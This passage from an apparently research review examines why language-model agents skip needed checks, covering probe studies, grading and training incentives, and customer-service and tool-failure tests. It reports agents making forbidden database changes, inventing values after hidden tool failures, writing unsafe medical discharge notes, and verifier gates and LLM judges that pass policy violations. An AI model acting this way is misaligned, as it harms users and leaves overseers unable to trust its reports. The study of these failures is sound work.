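The last column is calculated by subtraction. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, even if all the probe's errors fell on questions where the model chose wrongly, the probe would still be right on 32.16 of the 41.58 percentage points of mismatches. Most of the arithmetic mismatches must therefore arise in the second stage. On TruthfulQA, the minimum is less than half, so the claim that most mismatches arise in the second stage depends on the question-by-question comparison.

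Steering showed that the action direction affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the state towards "call" on questions where the model had skipped a needed call, it made a call in 98% to 100% of cases, except for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA (66.2%). Pushing the other way suppressed 94.5% to 100% of unnecessary calls. The researchers did not steer the need direction, because they could not tell from the output whether they had changed the model's recognition that it needs a call. They accept that the evidence for the need probe is only correlational.

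### Does the probe measure what the model recognises?

The researchers trained the probe on hundreds or thousands of examples of the model's own successes and failures, a record the model did not have when deciding whether to call. The probe could learn that Llama-3.2-3B tends to get long sums wrong, then predict need well by reading the length of the sum from the hidden state, even if the model had never linked length to its own chance of error. The gap between the probe's predictions and the model's actions would then reflect what the probe learned in training, rather than the model's failure to act on a need it had represented.

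The probes did better on arithmetic than on factual questions, which fits this explanation. Hard arithmetic problems are usually longer or contain larger numbers, while hard factual questions often look like easy ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this visible complexity makes the need for a tool call easier to detect in arithmetic.

In another test, Cheng and colleagues first asked models whether a tool was necessary for a question, yes or no, and then told them to answer it. The yes-or-no replies predicted actual need poorly, scoring no higher than 0.23 on the scale used for the probes, but the models usually acted on them. On arithmetic, reply and action disagreed on only 2% to 20% of the problems. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B replied that no tool was necessary for every question, and it never searched.

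If the reply is the better measure of what a model recognises, most of the error occurs at the first stage, and overconfidence explains it better than a failure to act. The researchers object to this reading for two reasons. A model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written, and on 18% to 49% of questions, asking the model changed its decision to call, so the replies may not reflect what happens in ordinary use.

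*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found a gap even between models' explicit judgements and their actions. The researchers took the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B, mostly because it failed to make calls it needed, and 1.96 points for the version that reasons before it answers. Every task required an external tool, so the test cannot show whether reasoning also adds unnecessary calls.

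For closure bias, distinguishing weak coupling from a lean towards answering matters more than distinguishing recognition from action. If a model's internal sign that it needs a tool has little effect on its decision, the model will both make unnecessary calls and miss needed ones, as these models did. Closure bias also requires something that pushes the decision towards answering. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* suggests that the two can be separated. Steering every request shifts the model's general tendency to call tools, so it reduces unnecessary calls but also causes the model to miss needed ones. The paper's method, PRISMS, steers only when a detector finds signs of an error, and it reduced calls to non-existent tools without the same loss of ability.

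Inside the model, the residual term b in the checking rule would correspond to a constant push against calling. Cheng and colleagues found a direction that changes the number of calls, but they did not test whether a finished-looking draft moves the model's state along it. They also recorded only whether the model called, not whether it presented its unaided answer as settled. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) calls the closest behaviour "tool bypass", an unwarranted direct answer despite missing evidence.

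### When2Tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, started from the opposite complaint, that agents call tools too often. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments. Fifteen require one step of work and three require a chain of three steps, each of which needs the previous result. The environments cover three reasons for using a tool:

- **Scale:** the model knows how to do the calculation, but the numbers may be too large. The tasks range from 20 + 20 to multiplying numbers in the billions.
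- **Knowledge:** the model may not know the fact. It might have to name the capital of France or give the year of an invented treaty.
- **Execution:** the model knows the rules but could lose track of the steps, for example when it predicts the output of a long program.

Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks, for a total of 2,700 test tasks. Without tools, six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks, 54.4% on the medium ones and 15.5% on the hard ones.

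With ordinary instructions, the models made more calls than they needed on the one-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking for calls "only if necessary" hardly changed anything. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, including useful ones. For Qwen3-14B, Sun and colleagues report that this instruction saved 0.59 calls per easy task and reduced accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. On hard tasks, it saved 0.47 calls per task and reduced accuracy by 27.3 points.

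The researchers also asked the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. This helped some Qwen models avoid calls on easy tasks, but it almost eliminated calls by the two Llama models. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama models often wrote that they would use a tool but then didn't produce a valid call. ToolFailBench would count such replies as tool skips.

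Sun and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether a task needed a tool, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. A task counted as needing a tool if the model had failed it without one. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random task that needed a tool above a random task that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The six probes scored 0.89 to 0.96 on tasks left out of training.

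The researchers conclude from this that the models "already know" when they need tools. Here too, the probes may be relying on surface cues, a possibility the researchers partly tested. Within each difficulty level, the probes still scored 0.83 to 0.96, so they had learned more than how to tell easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and a probe could score well by recognising which kinds a model tends to fail. Probes trained on three of the five environments in a category also worked on the other two, which makes it less likely that they had only memorised particular environments.

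Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B just to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When the original probe guided the model's decisions, accuracy was 84.8% with 0.456 calls per task. With the difficulty probe, accuracy was 82.2% with 0.469 calls. Training the original probe on labels based on the model's own failures helped, but a crude measure of difficulty did nearly as well at that setting. The researchers say these results do not establish that the original probe is independent of surface cues.

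Probes are also less accurate outside the benchmark. When Sun and colleagues applied a probe trained on When2Tool to six sets of search questions, it scored 0.67 to 0.80. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS and Gemma to predict whether the next step of a task required a tool. For GPT-OSS, the probe missed 267 of the 1,027 steps that required a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that did not.

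### A sentence that changes the decision

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, Probe&Prefill, which uses the probe to choose how the model's reply begins. If the probe predicts that the model can answer without a tool, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. On the one-step tasks, the method reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average, but the effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

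A probe was also a better guide than the model's own statements. With Qwen3-4B at about 0.76 calls per task, using the probe gave 90.4% accuracy, while using the model's answer to whether it could solve the task without tools gave 87.1%. This supports the view that the hidden state contains usable information that the model does not report, whatever its source.

The most relevant result for closure bias comes from the three-step tasks, on which the two Llama models made too few tool calls. With ordinary instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls on 450 tasks and got 62.4% right. With Probe&Prefill, it made up to 1,789 calls in its most accurate setting and got 80.3% right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%. The models could evidently use the tools but often did not start or continue the necessary calls.

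For the larger model, however, the internal signal may have contributed little. An instruction that made tool use mandatory, with no probe, raised its accuracy to 77.8%. The same instruction raised the smaller model's accuracy only to 42.4%, so the opening sentence or the probe contributed more to that model's gain. Starting every reply with "I need to use a tool" would separate their effects. If that worked as well, the gain came from prompting the models to call a tool, as closure bias predicts, and not from better information about which tasks required one.

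The other models had no such general problem. Qwen3-1.7B did better on the three-step tasks with far fewer calls, reaching 59.2% accuracy with 85 calls, against 21.2% with 1,180. All of these models are small or fairly old. Outside researchers cannot record the activations of the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether the same signals exist in them.

### Does early settling predict errors?

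Researchers use probes to look for a need to call a tool at one moment. Mehta and Datta, who also tested the commitment message, looked for signs that an agent had settled on a course before it finished. Using the same Llama model and 100 questions, they recorded the hidden state at the end of the fourth step in each of ten runs per question. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the states of every pair of runs on the same question. They call a high average "representational commitment" because runs with different random choices have reached similar internal states.

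The number of steps the agent took varied less on questions with more similar states (correlation −0.35). It varied about four times as much on the 25% of questions with the least similar states as on the 25% with the most similar. The correlation was also negative for two other models, and reached −0.83 for the Llama model on another dataset.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and also tend to continue in the same way. Overlap in the text the runs had read predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers controlled for that overlap, the hidden states had no significant relationship with variation.

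The similarity measure also did not identify errors. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Probes trained to predict whether an individual run was correct scored between 0.34 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful, similarity did not predict how much the runs varied.

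The measure could still help decide where to direct effort. From the first few steps of three runs, a monitor could predict with a score of 0.81 whether the agent's behaviour on a question would be stable. But if ten runs of the support agent all read the same email and reply that the refund went out on Monday, their internal states will probably be very similar whether or not the company has paid. To connect early settling with closure bias, researchers would have to measure early settling on tasks like Bronder's, where a program can check whether the question was still open when the agent settled.

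## What grading and training reward

An agent might skip a check because it tends to avoid using tools, or because it tends to answer almost any question. The second tendency should also appear in tests without tools, on questions where the right response is to withhold an answer.

### Answering when no option is right

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five language models for premature closure, a familiar problem in human diagnosis. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which follows the style of US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. In a second run, a safety rule required them to abstain unless they were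 highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

The table gives the share of questions without a correct option on which each model chose one anyway:

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety rule | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
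| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

The safety rule reduced the average from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, but it also lost accuracy on the unaltered questions. The other four models lost only 1.0 percentage point on average, so they could abstain more often without giving up many correct answers.

The exam format probably explains some of this readiness to choose. Exam questions normally have a right option, so picking the option that seems closest is usually a good policy. A model may also have believed that one of the remaining options was right.

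Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health. In 181 of them, the patient gave too little information but nothing suggested danger. For example, one patient described recurrent hand tremors with almost no context, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses. The models answered these 181 low-risk questions prematurely 73% to 96% of the time. On 180 questions that were just as vague but possibly urgent, the rate was 5% to 36%.

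The researchers suggest that models react to explicit signs of danger but not to missing information. However, they counted an answer to a low-risk question as premature if the model didn't ask for clarification, and an answer to an urgent one as premature if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sent every urgent case to hospital and never asked a question would pass on the urgent questions, so the difference between the two groups does not show that models notice missing information better when the stakes are high. The ordinary instructions also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages asking for clarification. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate of premature answers, but it also judged the main results.

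The models' ranking changed with the task, which suggests that readiness to answer isn't a single trait. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an option most often in the exams but gave the fewest premature answers to 191 questions that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe advice. Some of those questions needed no further information. In one, a child had clear signs of appendicitis and the user asked for notes to send him home. Claude and Grok 3 wrote the notes even though they had enough evidence to object, so that failure is better described as following an unsafe instruction than as stopping too early.

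None of these tests gave the models a tool, so they can show only whether a model will answer without enough support, not whether it would make a resolving call if it could. A model that gives unsupported answers may still use its tools often. The models that Xie and colleagues tested searched more than they needed to and still answered questions that had no answer. In the HealthBench conversations, a model could have asked the patient for the missing facts, which resembles a tool call. But a question takes up the patient's time and a ledger query doesn't, so a model might avoid one and not the other.

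### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading may be one reason agents answer when they could check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and select models with tests that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) traces false answers partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests score that the same as a wrong answer, so even a weak guess has a higher expected score.

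If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure, and will look like the better model. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

They propose that tests should deduct points for errors and state the rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

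p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. An error loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. The paper misprints the 3-point penalty as 2.

The paper's mathematics is sound and shows that guessing is the best strategy under common tests. But it does not show that the tests caused the guessing, because the researchers did not train models under different grading rules to see whether their behaviour changed.

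### Why a missing check needs another explanation

The argument changes when the agent has a tool. With the same chances as before in the refund example (80% without the query, 99% with it), these are the agent's expected scores before any deduction for the query:

| What the agent does | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the company paid, without checking | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
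| Admits that it has not checked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queries the ledger, then answers | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The query ranks first in every column, and the penalty only affects whether the unchecked claim or the admission ranks second. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why an agent without a tool claims to know, but it gives an agent a reason to check when it has a reliable tool that takes little effort to use.

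Kalai and colleagues point out that grading still rewards models with search for guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. This fits Bronder's replays, in which Qwen kept its unsupported claim after every uninformative result. But this incentive doesn't explain why Qwen sometimes made no query at all.

Training experiments mostly support the idea that rewards for accuracy encourage useful tool calls. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this raised the average number of working calls on a mathematical task from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy also rose. Fang and Sun (2026) report a larger change in *AdaTIR* for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code. Its calls per problem on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,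 rose from 0.48 to 2.02, and its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 33.8%. The reward was not the only cause, because the model had first trained on example solutions.

With image tools, the same kind of reward can have the opposite effect. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that tool calls fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved. A bonus for tool use kept the number of calls high, but accuracy rose only modestly. The model had apparently learned to manage mostly without the tools, so many of the calls it dropped were probably no longer worth making.

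Tool use also depends on what earlier training rewarded. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per sample. Another model, which had first gone through a stage that rewarded tool use, made three to five calls under the same accuracy reward. A habit can therefore persist after the reward that produced it is removed. An agent might skip checks for the same reason, if it learned to answer on tasks without tools and later training did not correct the habit.

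### Penalties on tool calls

Developers who want agents that are cheaper to run can subtract points for each tool call during training. This penalty may plausibly lead agents to skip checks, and researchers have tested that directly.

Fang and Sun trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with and without a penalty, allowing one call per problem. They applied the penalty only to correct attempts, and only on problems that the model did not find too hard:

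| Training reward | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: calls | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 26.7% | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Accuracy and call penalty | 30.0% | 0.33 | 20.0% | 0.27 |
| Accuracy and limited call penalty | 33.3% | 0.50 | 26.7% | 0.70 |

The ordinary penalty removed about two thirds or more of the calls. Accuracy rose on one year's problems and fell on the other's, but each competition has only 30 problems, so the changes are one or two answers. The run with the ordinary penalty also became unstable and collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that penalties reduce calls, but only weak evidence that they reduce accuracy.

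Mathematics is also a special case because a model can learn to do calculations that it once gave to a tool. With the limited penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model cut its Python calls on easy word problems from 0.83 to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. Training could not teach the support agent what the ledger records about a new refund. When Fang and Sun tried the method on questions that needed a web search, calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. They stopped that training early because the models tended to collapse, which may have limited the effect.

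Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, show what can happen when the agent needs the information. They retrained Qwen3.5 models with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which rewards correct answers more when they take fewer calls. They tested the results on GAIA, a set of long tasks for general assistants, and on 2Wiki and HotpotQA, where most questions require two facts:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Calls before | Accuracy after | Calls after |
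|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, GAIA | 40.2% | 8.26 | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| 4B, GAIA | 27.5% | 8.27 | 28.1% | 4.14 |
| 4B, 2Wiki | 66.0% | 3.09 | 52.0% | 1.51 |
| 4B, HotpotQA | 45.2% | 2.89 | 30.6% | 0.77 |

On GAIA, the models made about 40% to 50% fewer calls and answered just as well. They had many unnecessary calls to cut, since a judge model found that 68% of the untrained models' calls on GAIA were removable. On the shorter questions, the 4-billion-parameter model cut its calls by half or more, but its accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points because it had learned to skip searches it needed.

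These figures compare the trained models with untrained ones. Ye and colleagues did not run the same training without the penalty, so something else in the training could have caused part of the loss. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, almost stopped calling tools during training, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, it again stopped calling them, and its success rate on the training tasks fell.

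### How a tiny penalty can remove a useful check

A small penalty should not stop an agent from making a valuable call, but a common training method can magnify it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of the number of calls. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.1. Fang and Sun warn that this can give a correct attempt a negative advantage.

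The refund example shows how far this could go. Suppose that the agent queries the ledger in half of its attempts and otherwise repeats the email, that the ledger is always right, and that each query loses 0.01 points:

| Training case | Reward with query | Reward without query | Advantage with query | Advantage without query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email is right (80% of cases) | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
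| The email is wrong (20% of cases) | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Because the agent can't tell the two kinds of case apart before it checks, training pushes it away from the query in four of every five cases and towards it in one, by the same amount each time. It learns to skip the query, even though the query raises its average reward from 0.80 to 0.99. This illustrative calculation follows from the formula but is not a result from either paper.

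This would explain where a reluctance to check might come from. The reluctance would not accurately reflect the penalty for checking, because even a negligible penalty could produce it. It would also be hard to reverse, because once no attempt includes a query, training has no successful example of checking to reinforce.

Both teams designed ways to prevent this. Fang and Sun calculate separate advantages for accuracy and for making fewer calls, and limit the latter, which produced the last row of their results above. Ye and colleagues penalize the model for evidence it never obtained and add a successful example with tool calls to every group. On HotpotQA, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged only 1.25 calls in the setting with fewer calls and still got 44.8% right, close to the untrained model's score. But in the same setting, their 9-billion-parameter model fell from 75.8% to 63.2%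 on 2Wiki. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) more simply allows some extra calls before the penalty starts, because a flat penalty would be too harsh on tasks that involve gathering information. For example, a task that should take four calls is allowed six.

Bonuses for tool calls have the reverse problem. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus raised a computer-using agent's tool use from 0.02 to 0.29, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't change. Many of the calls ran without error but achieved nothing. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gave an extra 0.1 points for correct answers that used a tool, which increased both helpful and harmful calls. In signal detection terms, these rewards shifted the models' criterion for calling a tool without clearly improving their sensitivity to when a call would help.

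None of these experiments shows that the developers of leading commercial agents use such penalties. The experiments also measured the number of calls and correct answers, but not whether the agents presented unchecked answers as settled.

Penalties on reply length might have a similar effect, because a call adds text and steps. They might also lead an agent to leave out the admission that it has not checked. But Fang and Sun and Ye and colleagues penalized calls, not text, so extending their results to length is a conjecture.

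### Learning from examples

Models also learn from transcripts of other models' work. If the models in those transcripts often answer from memory, a smaller model may copy the habit without having the same knowledge. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, which searched less than larger models despite having less knowledge. In one case, it wrote that it needed to search for the director of the film *The Great Silence*, but then named the wrong man from memory without searching.

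The researchers had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, answer 18,000 HotpotQA questions with a search tool. They trained the small model on the successful transcripts, a process called distillation. The larger model sometimes relied on memory in these transcripts, so for a second version they told it to act as if it knew nothing and to search for every fact. They removed any transcript in which it still answered from memory, for example with the words "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy.

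In a third version, the small model wrote its own transcripts under the same instruction, and training moved its word choices towards those of the larger model. The scores measure how closely the words of each answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| Small model, ordinary transcripts | 1.89 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 53.2 |
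| Small model, always-search transcripts | 2.47 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 70.6 |
| Small model, always-search with its own transcripts | 2.84 | 56.2 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Large model, untrained | 3.02 | 60.3 | 69.9 | 73.1 |

The search counts are for HotpotQA. The paper's summary reports a gain of 15.3 points over ordinary distillation on that benchmark, but the scores show a gain of 9.7. The 15.3 points are the gain over the untrained model. There was no gain on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark, where training on the always-search transcripts gave a score of 10.0 and training on the ordinary ones gave 10.1.

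The always-search version scored 15 points higher than the untrained model on HotpotQA and took little more than a second longer per question (about 3.1 seconds, compared with about 1.8). The searches that the untrained model skipped were therefore worth making in most uses. However, some of the untrained model's failures were badly formatted calls, which are not closure events.

The training also helped when searches failed. When the researchers replaced 10% of the search results with failures, the untrained model and the one with ordinary transcripts lost 12.1 points, while the two always-search versions lost 2.3 and 1.7. The always-search models tended to try another search in cases where the untrained model made up an answer.

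Liu and colleagues then tested whether the small model could safely skip searching when it was most confident. They used a probe to pick the 5% of queries with the highest confidence and made the model answer those from memory. This reduced its score by 4.8 or 9.0 points, depending on the training, compared with 0.3 points for the large model. A rule to always search suits a model that knows little, but the model does not learn from it to recognise when a search is unnecessary.

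The experiment shows that examples strongly affect how often a model searches. It is weaker evidence that ordinary examples cause under-searching, because the model searched slightly more after ordinary training than before it. The model already searched too little, and those examples did not correct this. Liu and colleagues varied where the information in the transcripts came from, not how fluent or complete the final answers looked, so it is still a conjecture that polished endings alone teach a model to stop early.

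### Raters who cannot see the check

Developers also train models on ratings from people or from other models, and raters may prefer a complete reply to one with an acknowledged gap. That preference could explain why a model leaves out a caveat, but not, by itself, why it skips a check, because a reply can look just as complete whether or not the model checked it.

The missing step may be that the rater doesn't know the right answer. Suppose that a rater accepts a share g of wrong answers because they sound convincing. An unchecked claim then earns p + g(1 − p) on average, and a checked one earns q + g(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer is right after the check. The advantage of checking shrinks to:

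(q − p)(1 − g)

In the refund example, this is 0.19 if the rater catches every error and 0.095 if the rater misses half of them. If the rater can see only the reply, not the ledger, g may be close to 1, and the query adds almost no reward. Even a slight preference for quick replies would then favour the unchecked claim. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar weakness in benchmarks graded by language models, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

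This explanation is also a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training two copies of an agent on ratings of the same replies. Raters for the first copy would see the record of tool calls and the true answer, while raters for the second would see only the reply. If the explanation is right, the second copy should make fewer useful tool calls than the first.

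## Longer tasks and agents in everyday use

Agents in everyday use often change records as well as answer questions. If an agent cancels a booking without checking whether the rules allow it, checking afterwards may be too late to undo the cancellation. Longer tasks also have more points at which an agent can stop gathering evidence, which makes each failure harder to classify.

### Forbidden changes in a customer-service test

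Im (2026) studied such actions in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and can read and change a database. A written policy sets out which changes it may make. Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times each with both GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

Im defines a premature commitment as a change to the database in a task where the answer key expects none. For example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it. A simple program finds these cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the log records one. These are the results without any added safeguards, where an episode is one complete conversation:

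| Tasks | Episodes | Premature commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 300 | 58 | 19.3% |
| Retail | 240 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Total | 540 | 60 | 11.1% |

The two models had similar rates on the airline tasks (18.0% and 20.7%). Im suggests that the airline and retail rates differ because of the tasks. The airline policy requires the agent to refuse under many conditions, and the tasks are set up to encourage violations, while few retail tasks require a refusal. The totals include tasks that called for a change, where a premature commitment is impossible by definition. The rate among airline tasks that required a refusal must therefore be higher than the overall airline rate of 19.3%.

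An agent could make a forbidden change because it never looked up the fare class, because it looked it up and misapplied the rule, or because it gave in to the customer. Only the first cause resembles a closure event. In the cancellation that Im traced, nothing in the conversation showed that the conditions for cancelling were met, which suggests a skipped check. But Im does not sort the 60 cases into skipped checks and misapplied rules.

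The 11.1% isn't an upper limit on skipped checks either, because an agent can make a permitted change without checking that it is permitted. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even when the database ended up correct. Some of these cases may be lucky outcomes like the ones in Bronder's tables.

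Agents also made the opposite mistake of failing to make a required change. Two people labelled 120 episodes by hand and found 13 such failures and 11 premature commitments. The sample was not a simple random one and included episodes with safeguards, so these counts don't show which mistake agents are more prone to.

### Gates that lacked the evidence

Im also tested three safeguards, called gates, that act before the agent changes the database. GPT-4.1 mini served as a verifier, which read the proposed change and decided whether the evidence supported it. The gates differ in what happens when the verifier objects:

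| Gates in use | What happens after an objection |
|---|---|
| Verification | The software logs the objection and makes the change anyway. |
| Verification and correction | The agent can revise the change up to twice, then the last version goes ahead. |
| Verification, correction and safe termination | The agent can revise the change up to twice, then the software blocks it and hands the case to a person. |

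Even with all three gates, Im found no significant fall in premature commitments. For GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, only the run without gates had a premature commitment in 11 pairs of runs, and only the run with gates had one in 4 pairs. For GPT-4.1, each outcome occurred in 9 pairs. On the retail tasks, where there were few premature commitments to prevent, the gates may have done harm. With GPT-4.1, they turned 17 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

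The records of two retail episodes suggest why. The verifier saw only the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to its first 800 characters, or only the last 8 if that was still too long. In one episode, the customer wanted a legitimate change to a pending order, but the word "pending" came at character 950 of the tool result. The verifier objected five times, mostly on the ground that the conversation did not confirm the order's status, and the software blocked the change. In the other episode, the shortened text left out the step where the customer proved their identity. The verifier objected three times and the agent gave up.

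The verifier treated an incomplete record as complete, an error that can cause a closure event, and it had no tool to read the rest. ECLoop, the system that improved coding agents' repairs, avoids this problem by tracking the agent's actual commands. Im did not fix the verifier and rerun the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the result the missing text explains. The retail tasks were more exposed, since 59.4% of their tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline tasks.

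### Why the judges missed forbidden changes

A company that has no answer key for its customers' requests may ask a language model to read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Im tested several such judges on the 120 labelled episodes, giving them the full transcripts:

| Judge | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
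| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The transcripts included the tool calls, so the judges could see that the agent had made the change. The GPT-4.1 models still passed nearly every forbidden change when they had the policy and the full text, so missing information does not explain their errors. In the cancellation example, the conversation ended politely and smoothly. The judges may have assessed how well the conversation went instead of whether the policy allowed the change, but Im did not test this.

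The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad ones. Without the policy, it marked as failures 34 of the 53 episodes in which people had judged the decision about changing the database wrong, and 11 of the 55 fully correct ones. With the policy, those counts rose to 51 and 40. In a signal detection calculation, which is rough because it ignores the sampling weights, the model's sensitivity stayed at about 1.2, while its criterion for failing an episode moved from about +0.2 to −1.2.

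The simple program caught all 11 premature commitments, but this was guaranteed because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change, which is what the program looks for. The 11 cases are also a small sample. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, and before discussion they agreed on only 75% of the decisions about whether a change was right.

The judges' errors still matter for the idea that raters reward unchecked claims. That explanation was based on raters being unable to see whether the agent had checked, but these judges had the record of tool calls and still passed most of the failures. If a developer trained an agent on such verdicts, a forbidden cancellation would usually earn the same reward as a correct refusal. Im studied evaluation, not training, so this is a conjecture.

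### When the check returns nothing usable

An agent may also query the right record and get nothing useful back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested this with 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank account balance, from fictional company systems. The study forced the model to call the tool, then returned an unusable result to that call and every retry. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for information that the tool was supposed to provide.

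A reply counted as "dishonest" if it presented a value without a warning, or if it refused for a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from a model that had a tool for accessing them. Nearly all the dishonest replies were of the first kind. The label describes the text of the reply and does not establish that the model intended to deceive.

These are the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash when its instructions told it to base its answer on the value from the tool:

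| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the required field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
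| A timeout | Error | 0% |

The model reported every open failure, such as timeouts, honestly, which suggests that it often did not recognise the hidden ones. If it had a strong general tendency to finish, it should have invented some values after timeouts too. It did worst when something unusable appeared in place of the value. Similarly, models working on Madiraju's mathematics problems were less likely to flag a gap when they had an unsupported number to fill it with.

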